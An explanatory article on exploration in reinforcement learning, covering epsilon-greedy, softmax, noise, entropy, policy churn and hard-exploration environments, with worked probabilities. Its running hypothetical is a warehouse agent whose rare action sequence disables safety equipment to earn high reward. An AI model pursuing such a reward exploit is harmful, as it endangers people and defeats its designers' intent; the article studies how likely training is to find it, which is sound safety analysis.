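# Exploration in reinforcement learning: why it is not random, and whether training would find rare high-reward action sequences

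## What exploration is, and what the question asks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Researchers have used it to build programs that beat the best human players at Go, to control the plasma in fusion experiments, and to train language models further after they have learned to predict text. Exploration determines which actions the system tries. It matters because the system receives scores only for actions it has tried. Even a reward a hundred times the usual size has no effect on training if the system never takes the actions that earn it.

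### The learning loop

Suppose a software agent directs the work in a warehouse. It makes 12 decisions each shift, such as which aisle to clear or which conveyor to start, and each has 5 options. A counter at the exit measures the shift's output, and its reading is the reward.

One shift is an *episode*, or one attempt at the task from start to end. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each possible action $a$ in each situation $s$ a probability, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. The sequence of situations and actions in one episode is a *trajectory*, and the total reward along it is the *return*. In this warehouse, ordinary good work has a return of 1 and sloppy work has a lower return.

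Training runs in a loop:

1. The agent works through a batch of episodes, drawing each action from the policy's probabilities.
2. The learning algorithm compares the returns.
3. It adjusts the network so that actions from high-return trajectories become more probable and actions from low-return trajectories less so.
4. The adjusted policy produces the next batch.

The aim is to make the expected return as large as possible:

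$$J(\pi) = \sum_{\tau} P_\pi(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $R(\tau)$ its return, and $P_\pi(\tau)$ the probability that the policy $\pi$ produces it. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) uses the same objective with a discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight and is left out of the warehouse example.

In this loop, the policy being trained also generates the training data. Supervised learning, the method behind most image classifiers, instead trains a model to map inputs to outputs from a static, finite set of examples, as Jiang and colleagues define it. A network learning to tell cats from dogs receives the same photographs however bad its guesses are, and each label gives the right answer whatever the network guessed. A reward is much less informative than a label. If the agent starts conveyor 2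 and the shift returns 0.6, the agent has learned something about conveyor 2 and nothing about the other four options. The Interconnects newsletter post *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* adds that the reward arrives only after the action has passed through an uncertain and changing world, whereas a supervised dataset is closed and stationary.

Jiang and colleagues point out that because these agents train on their own experience, locally optimal behaviour easily reinforces itself and keeps the agent from better solutions. Suppose the first decent routine in the warehouse happens to use conveyor 2. The update makes the agent more likely to use conveyor 2, so the next batch of data contains more examples of it and less evidence about everything else.

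The loop above is *on-policy learning*, which uses only trajectories that the current policy has produced. Other algorithms reuse stored trajectories from older policies or human demonstrators. This gives them more data, but a policy or a person must still have produced each trajectory before the algorithm can learn from it.

### Exploring, exploiting and sparse reward

An agent *exploits* when it takes the action that looks best on present evidence, and *explores* when it takes a different action and so gathers evidence it would otherwise lack. To see why it needs both, suppose option A always gives a reward of 1, while option B gives 0 or 3 with equal chance. B is better, with an average reward of 1.5. But an agent that tries each option once and then sticks with the winner will get 0 from B half the time and settle on A for good. More training does not help, because the agent never tries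 B again. A few more tries of B would correct the error, though some of them would give no reward.

That problem involves a single decision. Twelve decisions in a row are harder. *Exploration and Exploitation*, a textbook section on the subject, explains that this is because rewards may come late, so early estimates of an action's value may be based on an unrepresentative sample. An excellent choice at step 3 can look worthless if the agent does not yet know how to follow it up at steps 4 to 12.

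The extreme form is *sparse reward*, where the agent receives reward only after a long sequence of correct actions. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) calls such tasks almost impossible for exploration that only adds randomness to the choice of action, since the agent has no local indication of how to improve. The usual remedy is an *intermediate reward* for part of the sequence, so that the agent can learn that part before it finds the rest.

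The ordinary work in the warehouse earns something every shift, so its rewards are not sparse. But Jiang and colleagues observe that even where rewards are plentiful, discovering a pocket of higher reward may be like solving a sparse-reward problem for an agent stuck in a local optimum. Plentiful small rewards do not make a large, isolated one easier to find, and they may well train the agent away from it.

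### Three meanings of "random"

People often say that reinforcement learning explores "at random". "Random" has at least three meanings here, and an exploration rule can be random in one sense but not in the others.

- **Involving chance.** A draw of random numbers affects which action the agent takes, so two runs from the same starting point can differ.
- **Uniform.** Every available action has the same probability, which in the warehouse means one in five for each option.
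- **Blind.** The rule keeps no record of what is still unknown, so it cannot favour an action on the ground that the action is untried.

| How the agent picks an action | Involves chance | Uniform | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | yes | yes | yes |
| A draw from a partly trained policy | yes | no | yes |
| A draw with extra weight on rarely tried options | yes | no | no |
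| Always the least-tried option, ties broken by a fixed order | no | no | no |

Most exploration in practice involves chance, but very little of it is uniformly random. The agent samples actions from its policy, which after a few updates makes some actions much more likely than others. Even epsilon-greedy, a well-known rule that includes uniform choices, makes them in only a small fraction of steps and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. A network's structure affects exploration even before training. In a mathematical analysis of agents driven by very wide networks with random weights, IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, reports that the architecture and activation functions determine how the agents explore.

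In the technical literature, "random" exploration usually means blind exploration. In 1992, Sebastian Thrun divided exploration methods into *undirected* ones, which add chance to the choice of action without recording what is still unknown, and *directed* ones, which seek out situations or actions about which little is known. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as the general division, then sorts the methods into its own finer categories. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the amount of exploration needed generally grows exponentially with the number of situations when exploration is undirected, but can grow polynomially when it is directed.

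Exploration can be blind, in that it keeps no record of what is unknown, without being uniform. *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) conflates the two when it defines undirected exploration as giving each of $A$ actions the probability $1/A$. That definition excludes sampling from a partly trained policy, which is also blind. Anyone who pictures exploration as uniform will assume that every sequence comes up at the same rate, and that finding a rare one only takes enough episodes. A real policy visits some sequences constantly and others very seldom, so the uniform rate is a poor guide to how often they occur and can be far too high or far too low.

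### How probable a trajectory is

The probability of a whole trajectory follows from the probabilities of its steps. For an episode with $H$ decisions,

$$P_\pi(\tau) = p(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{H} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The probability of a particular episode is the probability of starting in its first situation, times the probability that the policy picks the first action there, times the probability that the environment then produces the second situation, times the probability that the policy picks the second action, and so on to the end of the episode.

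Training changes only the $\pi$ factors. The $p$ factors belong to the environment, and the agent has to take them as they come.

Because the factors multiply, a trajectory's probability falls quickly with its length and is very sensitive to any single step. Suppose a trajectory needs three actions, to which the policy gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the required environment transitions are certain except for one, which has probability 0.9. The product is 0.009, or about one episode in 111. If training raises the last action's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the trajectory occurs in about one episode in 12. If training lowers that probability to 0.001, the trajectory occurs in about one episode in 11,000, even though the other two actions are as likely as before.

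### Unreachable is not the same as impossible

A trajectory is *impossible* if one of its factors is zero. The zero normally comes from the environment, because the usual output layer of a policy network gives every action a probability above zero. It can also come from the designers' choice of simulator. Jiang and colleagues stress that a static simulator offers experience only within the domain its designers built. For example, if a simulated warehouse has no safety equipment, no trajectory can include switching it off.

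A much larger class of trajectories is possible on paper and absent in practice. Say a trajectory has probability $p$ in each episode and training lasts $N$ episodes. The chance of sampling it at least once is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

Over a million episodes, a trajectory with a one-in-a-million chance per episode has a 63% chance of being sampled at least once. For a one-in-a-hundred-million trajectory, the chance is just under 1%. A behaviour is *effectively unreachable* if it is possible but has less than a 1% chance of being sampled even once in the whole training run. The 1% cut-off is a convention, and which behaviours fall below it depends on the number of episodes. Over a hundred million episodes, the one-in-a-hundred-million trajectory would also have a 63% chance of being sampled.

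The formula treats $p$ as constant, but $p$ usually changes because the policy changes after every batch. If $p_k$ is the trajectory's probability in episode $k$, given that it has not yet occurred, the chance of at least one visit is $1 - \prod_k (1-p_k)$, which is at most the sum of the $p_k$. Training may therefore have a realistic chance of sampling a behaviour early on but not later, or the reverse.

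Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, define a related but different notion. They call a situation "significant" at level $\delta$ if some policy reaches it with probability at least $\delta$. Their example has one situation that no action leads to and another that even the best policy reaches only once in a million episodes. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$ both are insignificant, and an algorithm may ignore them. This is reasonable in their setting because the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so a situation reached that rarely adds next to nothing to any policy's return.

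But their measure assumes the best policy for reaching the situation, whereas training can use only the policies it actually passes through. For example, someone who knows the code to a combination lock opens it every time, so the open lock is significant at any threshold, even though someone turning the dials at random might never open it. Jin and colleagues say the central difficulty of exploration is that high reward may require a precise sequence of actions, in which case simple randomised strategies provably fail.

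### One bad sequence in the warehouse

We can add a lock of this kind to the warehouse. With 5 options for each decision, there are $5^{12}$, or 244,140,625, ways to make the first 12 decisions of an episode. Exactly one of these sequences disables the safety equipment and makes the counter record 100, and the designers don't know about it. Getting 11 of the 12 choices right earns nothing extra. The environment always responds to the same choices in the same way, so a policy that made those 12 choices with certainty would collect 100 in every episode.

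Such behaviour is a *reward exploit*, meaning it earns high reward in a way the designers did not intend. It also puts anyone on the warehouse floor in serious danger, but the reward has no term for that. Reward is the learning algorithm's only measure of a policy, and the policy that disables the safety equipment every shift earns the most.

Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, but that does not mean training will end up at the bad sequence. The objective is a sum over trajectories, with each trajectory's reward weighted by its probability. If the current policy produces the bad sequence, with its reward of 100, once in a hundred million episodes, the sequence contributes 0.000001 to the expected return, while ordinary good work contributes nearly 1. The algorithm also learns from batches of sampled episodes, and a batch without the sequence contains no information about the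 reward of 100.

The question is whether training would ever find the sequence and, if so, whether the agent would learn to repeat it. Finding it depends on the product of probabilities above, which varies by many orders of magnitude across common exploration rules. Learning it depends on how the policy changes after a single return of 100 in a batch where every other return is 1. This assumes the agent discovers what an action does only by taking it. An agent that could predict the result beforehand might seek out the sequence or avoid it, and researchers disagree about which to expect.

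## How common exploration rules choose actions

The chance that training produces the warehouse's bad sequence depends on the probability the agent gives to each of the 12 actions in it, and the exploration rule shapes those probabilities. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, name epsilon-greedy, softmax choice and entropy regularisation as the most common strategies. Agents with continuous actions, such as robot arms, usually explore with Gaussian noise. All four methods are undirected, but they divide probability among the alternative actions differently.

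### Epsilon-greedy

An epsilon-greedy agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. With probability $1-\epsilon$ it takes the action with the highest estimate, which is its preferred or "greedy" action. With probability $\epsilon$ it draws uniformly from all $A$ actions. The uniform draw sometimes lands on the preferred action as well, so

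$$\pi(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} 1-\epsilon+\epsilon/A & \text{if } a \text{ is the preferred action} \\ \epsilon/A & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and five options, the preferred option has probability 0.92 and each of the others has 0.02.

A step in the 12-step bad sequence is a *departure* if it requires an option other than the preferred one. A sequence with $k$ departures has probability $0.02^k \times 0.92^{12-k}$, so each extra departure makes it 46 times less likely. The table compares two such cases with a uniform choice and with a policy that happens to give each required step a probability of one half.

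| How the agent chooses | Probability per episode | Chance of at least one hit in a million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon 0.1, all 12 steps are departures | about 4 in $10^{21}$ | about 4 in $10^{15}$ |
| Epsilon 0.1, 3 departures and 9 matches | about 1 in 265,000 | 98% |
| Uniform choice | about 1 in 244 million | 0.4% |
| Each correct step has probability 0.5 | 1 in 4,096 | practically 100% |

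Every row has the same sequence and number of episodes, but the chance of finding the sequence ranges from near 0% to near 100%. Under epsilon-greedy, if the sequence requires four departures from the greedy action, the chance of finding it in a million episodes is about 8%. If it requires five, the chance is about 0.2%, which makes the sequence effectively unreachable. With five or more departures, an agent choosing uniformly would be more likely to find it.

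Changing epsilon doesn't help much. For the sequence with three departures, the best value is about 0.31, which raises the probability to 1 in 55,000. For the sequence with 12 departures, the best value is 1, which is the uniform rule. Dabney and colleagues point out that every series of $k$ exploratory actions has the same probability, $(\epsilon/A)^k$, so changing epsilon cannot make one series more likely than another of the same length.

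Epsilon usually falls during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how DQN, an algorithm that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image, typically starts with a high epsilon to find useful behaviour and later uses a lower one to refine it. If epsilon falls to 0.01, each non-preferred option has a probability of only 0.002. The sequence with three departures then occurs about once in 134 million episodes, and a million episodes at that setting would have a 0.7% chance of including it. Lowering epsilon can therefore change the same sequence from nearly certain to very unlikely.

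### Softmax choice

Under epsilon-greedy, an option that looks slightly worse than the best is no more likely than one that looks disastrous. Softmax choice, also called Boltzmann exploration, grades them by their estimates:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/T)}{\sum_b \exp(Q(s,b)/T)}$$

The *temperature* $T$ controls how much the differences between the estimates affect the choice. At a very high temperature the choice is close to uniform, and as $T$ approaches zero the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. (Language models use the same formula to sample their next word, with learned scores in place of $Q$.) Suppose the estimates for five options are 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. At $T = 0.1$ the probabilities are about 0.72 and 0.27 for the top two and 0.005 for each of the rest. At $T = 1$ they are about 0.27 and 0.24 for the top two and 0.16 for each of the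 rest.

Softmax exploration therefore tends to try actions that look nearly as good as the preferred one. The early steps of the bad sequence earn nothing extra, so how often softmax takes them depends on how they affect ordinary work. If a required step would halve the shift's output, softmax at $T = 0.1$ takes it less often than epsilon-greedy would. If the step is harmless, its estimate may tie with that of the preferred option. If this happens at all 12 steps, and the other three options are at 0.5, each correct choice has a probability of 0.495 and the whole sequence comes up about once in 4,600 episodes. Softmax is much more likely to reach a dangerous sequence made of harmless steps than one that disrupts the work from the start.

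### Gaussian noise

A conveyor with a continuously variable speed has no list of options to draw from. The agent's network instead outputs a preferred value $\mu(s)$, and exploration adds noise from a normal distribution:

$$a = \mu(s) + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the typical size of the deviation. In some algorithms, the designers choose it. In Soft Actor-Critic, a common choice for robots, the network outputs $\sigma$ as well. *Fade to... Red?* (López and Cruz, 2026) gives that algorithm's formula as $a = \tanh(\mu(s) + \sigma(s) z)$, where tanh keeps the result within a fixed range.

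Gaussian noise is the most literally biased towards small departures from the preferred action. If the preferred conveyor speed is 2 metres per second and $\sigma$ is 0.1, a speed above 2.2 comes up about once in 44 draws, and one above 2.5 about once in 3.5 million. If something unusual happens only at 3 metres per second, the agent will in effect never see it until the preferred speed has moved most of the way there.

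### Sampling with an entropy bonus

Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the policy's probabilities directly and draw actions from them, so they need no separate rule for when to explore. The danger is that the probabilities become extreme too soon. The standard protection is a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

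With five options, entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and about 1.61 when all five are equally likely. It is 0.39 when one option has probability 0.92 and the others have 0.02 each. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) gives the usual form of the entropy bonus, which adds $\tau H$ to the reward at each step, where $H$ is the entropy and $\tau$ is its weight. The bonus is meant to keep the policy from becoming deterministic too early.

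For a single decision, the policy that maximises expected reward plus $\tau H$ is exactly the softmax rule with temperature $\tau$, so the entropy bonus has the same bias as softmax. It spreads probability mainly across options where doing so loses little expected reward. With $\tau = 0.01$, an option worth 0.1 less than the best one is about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen.

Still, these algorithms depend on the entropy term. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) reports that A3C, a policy-gradient algorithm, needs it to produce any sensible results on Atari games. For the related algorithm A2C, *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the policy eventually collapses when the entropy weight is too low. When the weight is too high, the policy stays close to uniform and never gets good at anything.

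### Why nearby improvements come first

Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) analyse epsilon-greedy, softmax and Gaussian noise together as "myopic exploration" in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. All three start from the agent's current estimates, so most of the data comes from near the greedy policy. Discovering a high reward farther from that policy may take an enormous number of episodes. But an agent can improve by finding any better policy close by, even if it isn't the best one.

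Their measure of how easily a rule finds an improvement combines these two points. In the simplest setting, with a finite number of situations and actions, it is

$$\alpha = \max_{\pi',\, c \ge 1} \frac{J(\pi') - J(\pi)}{\sqrt{c}}$$

where $\pi$ is the current greedy policy, $\pi'$ is any alternative, and $c$ has to be large enough that the exploring agent visits each situation and action at least $1/c$ times as often as $\pi$ and $\pi'$ do. A large gain counts for little if exploration hardly ever goes where the gain is. Up to smaller factors, their bound on the number of episodes the agent spends on a poor policy grows as $1/\alpha^2$.

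In the warehouse, an ordinary improvement might add 0.1 to the return and need one departure, while the bad sequence adds 99 and needs 12. The value of $c$ is about 125 for the ordinary improvement and about $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ for the bad sequence. The bad sequence's gain is 990 times larger, but its $1/\alpha^2$ is still about two trillion times larger. An epsilon-greedy agent would find and learn many small improvements before it had any realistic chance of finding the large one. Learning them would also change which actions it prefers, and therefore how many departures the bad sequence needs.

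Exponential exploration time of this kind is the worst case. Dann and colleagues wrote their analysis partly to explain why such crude rules often succeed, and *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* notes that epsilon-greedy is enough for a large share of Atari games.

### Dithering, and noise that persists

The rules described so far usually draw fresh noise at every step, which leads to *dithering*, where one random action takes the agent off its path and the next takes it back. If each of $n$ independent steps moves an agent one unit left or right with equal chance, it typically ends up about $\sqrt{n}$ units from where it started. After 100 steps it is about 10 units away, whereas an agent that picked a direction once and kept to it would be 100 units away.

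Dabney and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in an open grid whose greedy policy walks straight down. With epsilon at 0.5 or below, the agent was extremely unlikely to leave a narrow band around that line. Even with epsilon at 1, when every action was random, it took a very long time to reach the bottom corners.

In their remedy, the agent still explores with probability $\epsilon$ by picking a random action, but it then repeats that action for $n$ steps, with $n$ drawn from a distribution in which $P(n)$ is proportional to $1/n^2$. About 61% of draws give a single step, but the distribution has a heavy tail, so about 5% give 12 steps or more.

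Repeating exploratory actions makes the bad sequence more likely if it stays with one option and less likely if it keeps changing. Suppose epsilon is 0.1 and all 12 steps are departures. If the sequence is the same option 12 times, its probability rises from 4 in $10^{21}$ to roughly 1 in 900, because a single draw can cover the whole episode. If the required option changes at every step, the probability falls by a factor of about 240, because each of the first 11 exploratory actions has to stop after exactly one step.

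Repeating exploratory actions mostly helped in experiments. Dabney and colleagues found that it performed much better than ordinary epsilon-greedy on four small tasks with sparse rewards, including DeepSea, where only one sequence of actions earns a positive reward. Across 57 Atari games, adding repetition to a strong agent called R2D2 raised its median human-normalised score from 16.44 to 17.77 and cut its average shortfall against humans from 0.102 to 0.077. Exploration bonuses often did better on the hardest games but lost a good deal of performance on the rest. Dabney and colleagues also expected repetition to do worse in some environments, including mazes that turn every few steps and grids with obstacles that end the episode. *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found a fixed distribution of repeat lengths ineffective in complex tasks, especially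 those with a lot of physical contact.

For continuous actions, the equivalent is noise that is correlated over time. Engineers call noise white if it is independent at every step, pink if it is moderately correlated, and red if it is strongly correlated. López and Cruz drove a simulated robot arm with noise alone for 100 episodes of 50 steps per colour. The noise was the same size at any single step for every colour and differed only in its correlation over time. The gripper's greatest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm with white noise, 47.0 cm with pink and 61.4 cm with red.

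Noise that moves an agent further does not always help it learn more. In *Pink Noise Is All You Need*, Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues (2023) found that pink noise significantly outperformed white noise on a wide range of environments. For PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) recommends a weaker correlation, halfway between white and pink. But when López and Cruz trained agents on four manipulation tasks with sparse rewards, no colour or schedule of colours gave significantly better final performance than white noise. On average over the four tasks, agents learned significantly faster with 37 of the 48 alternatives than with white noise, but on one task, picking up and placing a block, they learned more slowly with 15 of the 48.

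### Exploration nobody designed

An agent can also try new things because its preferences keep changing. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often the greedy action changes when a network learns from one batch of data. In DoubleDQN, a variant of DQN, a single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of situations on average across 15 Atari games. In R2D2 the figure was about 6%. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of situations, the median guess was 1,000. The changes continued after performance had stopped improving, so many of them can't have been improvements. The researchers think the most likely cause is noisy updates combined with a deep network, in which an update based on a few situations alters the estimates for all the others.

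They then separated the effects of this churn from those of deliberate noise by training DoubleDQN in four ways. The baseline used an epsilon of 0.01. One variant set epsilon to zero after the first 2% of training. Another kept epsilon but reduced churn by choosing actions with a copy of the network that was refreshed only every 120,000 frames. The last variant did both. Without epsilon noise, the agent still performed well in many of the games. Reducing churn sometimes hurt performance even when the noise remained, and doing both often made performance collapse completely. *NFQ2.0* (2025) also found no significant difference in learning speed between epsilon values of 0 and 0.1, though on a much easier task, balancing a pole on a cart, with rewards shaped to guide the learning.

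When churn shifts an agent's value estimates, the agent follows its new preference consistently for a while, so it dithers less than it would under epsilon noise. It also probably mainly tries actions whose estimates were already close to the best. Schaul and colleagues suggest that this could help where some actions are deadly, and hurt where an agent needs an unlikely action to get unstuck.

The benefit of churn is disputed. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) also found churn in PPO and Soft Actor-Critic, and argued that it compounds across updates and biases learning. Penalizing unintended changes to the network's outputs improved performance in most of the paper's tests. This is compatible with the results of Schaul and colleagues, who found that refreshing the acting network about once every 1,000 updates preserved most of the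 exploration benefit, so an agent can probably lose a lot of churn before its exploration suffers.

Because of churn, the number of departures in the warehouse's bad sequence can change during training. A step that goes against the agent's preference now may agree with it a few updates later, so the figures in the table above describe the policy at only one moment.

### How a sharpening policy narrows its own search

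Churn changes which actions an agent prefers, but successful training also makes the preferences stronger. In policy-gradient learning, the action probabilities in each situation must sum to one, so raising the probability of one action lowers the others. An action can therefore become less likely without ever producing a bad result, because the agent tried something else that worked. The agent then tries that action less often and gets less evidence about it, which is the same self-reinforcing loop as with conveyor 2. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the end of this process, when the policy is deterministic and the agent never changes because it no longer tries different actions and so gets no evidence that they might be better.

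The loop also affects which situations the agent encounters. If the agent stops taking the action that leads to one corner of the warehouse, it collects no more data on what to do there, even if it would have tried many different actions in that corner.

Suppose the agent samples from a policy that gives one preferred action the same probability at every step and splits the remaining probability evenly among the other four. As training raises the preferred action's probability, the probability of the bad sequence changes as follows.

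| Preferred option / each other option | Sequence with 3 departures | Sequence with 12 departures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 / 0.20 (untrained) | 1 in 244 million | 1 in 244 million |
| 0.80 / 0.05 | 1 in 60,000 | 2 in $10^{16}$ |
| 0.92 / 0.02 | 1 in 265,000 | 4 in $10^{21}$ |
| 0.98 / 0.005 | 1 in 9.6 million | 2 in $10^{28}$ |
| 0.996 / 0.001 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in $10^{36}$ |

The sequence with 12 departures is unlikely at the start of training, before the agent has learned anything, and becomes less likely from then on. The sequence with three departures first becomes about 4,000 times more likely, because the agent has learned nine of the steps for other reasons, and then becomes less likely as the policy sharpens further. Training is most likely to find a sequence like this in the middle of the run, when the agent has learned most of the steps but still varies its actions enough to make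 the remaining departures.

A fixed epsilon keeps every action's probability at or above $\epsilon/A$. Sampling directly from the policy sets no such minimum. An entropy bonus helps keep the policy from concentrating on a few actions, but its weight limits its effect, and a large enough difference in reward will outweigh it.

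## How the environment makes a sequence easy or hard to reach

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tested the same algorithms on two benchmark mazes, each lasting 30 moves and with the same number of possible actions. In the first maze, an agent moving at random collected on average 6.1 of the 10 available points, and every algorithm learned to collect all 10. In the second, random movement earned almost nothing, and no algorithm learned to reach the goal. Because the exploration rules were the same in both, the difference in results comes from the mazes, mostly from how many mistakes an agent can make and still reach the goal.

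### The worst case

Laidlaw and colleagues first prove how bad things can get. Suppose an environment has $A$ actions and $T$ steps, and always responds to the same actions in the same way. Let $N$ be the number of steps an algorithm needs for at least an even chance of ending up with the best policy. For the best possible algorithm, facing the environment that is hardest for it,

$$T\left(\lceil A^T/2 \rceil - 1\right) \;\le\; N \;\le\; T\,\lceil A^T/2 \rceil$$

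Each episode has $T$ steps, so this comes to about half of $A^T$ episodes.

The upper limit holds because an agent that tries a random half of the $A^T$ sequences has at least an even chance of trying the best one.

The lower limit comes from considering $A^T$ versions of the environment that differ only in which single sequence earns a reward. Each failed episode returns zero and rules out only the version that rewards the sequence just tried. Until about half the sequences have failed, the agent cannot distinguish between more than half the versions. The algorithm must therefore give the same answer for all of them, and that answer is right for at most one.

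In the warehouse, this means about 122 million episodes. An agent that chooses uniformly and keeps no record of past attempts needs about 169 million for a 50% chance of finding the sequence, so a perfect record would shorten the search by only 28%.

The bound covers every algorithm, including directed ones, but its proof relies on an environment with less structure than most. In that environment, each sequence of actions leads to a different situation, and no situation indicates whether the agent's actions so far can still lead to the reward.

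### Chains and combination locks

The standard example of a hard exploration problem is a *chain*, which has only $n+1$ situations in a row. In each situation, one action moves the agent a step forward and the other sends it back to the start. Liu and Brunskill (2018) note in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* that an agent acting at random needs on the order of $2^n$ moves to reach the far end once, while a policy that always moves forward needs only $n$.

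The end is hard to reach because a wrong move sends the agent back to the start. If a wrong move sent it back only one place, as in an ordinary corridor, random movement would reach the end fairly soon.

| Length | Average moves if a mistake costs one place | Average moves if a mistake costs everything |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 156 | 8,190 |
| 50 | 2,550 | about 2 quadrillion |

A *combination lock* is a chain whose correct action can differ from one position to the next. Liu and Brunskill point out that in such environments the greedy action keeps undoing the agent's progress for a very long time, so epsilon-greedy does no better than uniform choice and probably does worse. The warehouse's bad sequence is a lock with 12 positions and 5 options at each, and one wrong choice wastes the whole shift. Chains are easier than the worst case if the agent can see how far along it is, because algorithms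 that steer it toward unfamiliar situations can then cross them efficiently.

Liu and Brunskill also see a chain in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps and returns to the start after dying. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a version shortened to 15 decisions, with a maximum score of 100. PPO and DQN each had 5 million steps, or more than 330,000 attempts, and both scored zero.

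### When random exploration is enough

Corridors are easy because the agent can undo its mistakes. Liu and Brunskill formalise this as a condition called *locally symmetric actions*. For any two situations, each action that leads from the first to the second must be paired with an action that leads back with the same probability. An agent acting at random then moves through a network whose connections all run both ways, and no situation is extremely rare in the long run.

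Their general theorem uses two quantities. The first is $\phi(s)$, the share of time a randomly acting agent spends in situation $s$ in the long run. The second, $\lambda$, measures how freely the agent moves between parts of the environment, and is small when there is a severe bottleneck. If neither $1/\min_s \phi(s)$ nor $1/\lambda$ grows faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, an agent that explores randomly and then acts greedily learns a near-optimal policy in a polynomial number of steps. In the chain, $\phi(s)$ halves with each place, so $1/\min_s \phi(s)$ grows exponentially with the chain's length and the condition fails.

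The condition requires more than a short route to every situation, since the chain has that too. Grid worlds usually meet it. Liu and Brunskill argue that the Atari game Pong roughly does as well, but only when it is drastically simplified by leaving out the ball's speed and the edges of the field.

These conditions guarantee that the agent tries every action in every situation, including any dangerous ones. An environment where an agent can easily recover from mistakes is good for learning, but for the same reason it does little to keep the agent from finding a reward exploit.

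### The same action every time, or a shuffled code

So far we have calculated as if the choice at each position were separate, but what a neural network learns in one situation affects its output in others.

*The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2018) discusses a chain in which a wrong action ends the episode and only the last position has a reward. In the "ordered" version, the correct action is the same at every position. The paper reports that a network fairly easily comes to predict that action everywhere and then suddenly solves the whole chain. In the "shuffled" version, the correct action for each position is chosen at random, so there is no pattern to generalise from, and the network's tendency to treat neighbouring positions alike hurts more than it helps.

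The chance of finding a sequence could depend heavily on whether its choices are independent. If a sequence had 100 positions with two actions at each, and each choice were an independent coin toss, all 100 would be right about once in $10^{30}$ tries. If a single shared preference decided all 100 choices, the chance would be one in two, and real networks lie somewhere between these two cases.

The published learning curves cover only the shuffled chain. Epsilon-greedy with an epsilon of 0.05 learned slowly when the chain was short and not at all when it was longer. A directed method from the same paper solved a shuffled chain of length 100 with the same kind of network. The network could therefore represent the sequence, and the obstacle for epsilon-greedy was finding it.

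In the warehouse, the number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how hard a sequence is to find. If the bad sequence repeated the same option 12 times, a network that came to favour that option for an unrelated reason might produce the sequence by accident. Favouring one option would not produce a code that changes at every step.

### The effective horizon

Liu and Brunskill's guarantee requires the agent to visit everything, which is more than it needs to do well. When Laidlaw and colleagues used an earlier version of this requirement to predict how long PPO would take, the typical prediction was off by a factor of about six million. They found that the value of random play better explains why ordinary training so often succeeds.

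The idea is that random play from a good position usually scores more than random play from a bad one. An agent can therefore compare its options by taking each one and then behaving at random. Their algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy or GORP, does exactly this:

1. Starting with the first decision, list every possible run of the next $k$ actions.
2. For each run, play $m$ episodes that repeat the actions already settled, then carry out the run, then act at random until the end.
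3. Average the returns, and settle on the first action of the best run.
4. Move on to the next decision and repeat.

GORP uses $T^2 A^k m$ steps in all. If $m_k$ is the smallest number of episodes per run that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy with lookahead $k$, the *effective horizon* is

$$H = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

and GORP needs $T^2A^H$ steps. The effective horizon replaces the full length $T$ in the exponent, so the search is much shorter whenever $H$ is well below $T$.

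If the bad sequence were the only source of reward in the warehouse, with ordinary work earning nothing, GORP would need about the same number of shifts at $k=1$ as at $k=8$. With $k=1$, random play completes the sequence after a correct first step about once in 49 million shifts, so GORP needs tens of millions of shifts for each of the five options. With $k=8$, there are 390,625 runs to compare, and random play finishes the correct one about once in 625 shifts. In both cases, multiplying the number of choices by the shifts needed for each gives about 244 million, so the effective horizon is about 12, the full length of the sequence.

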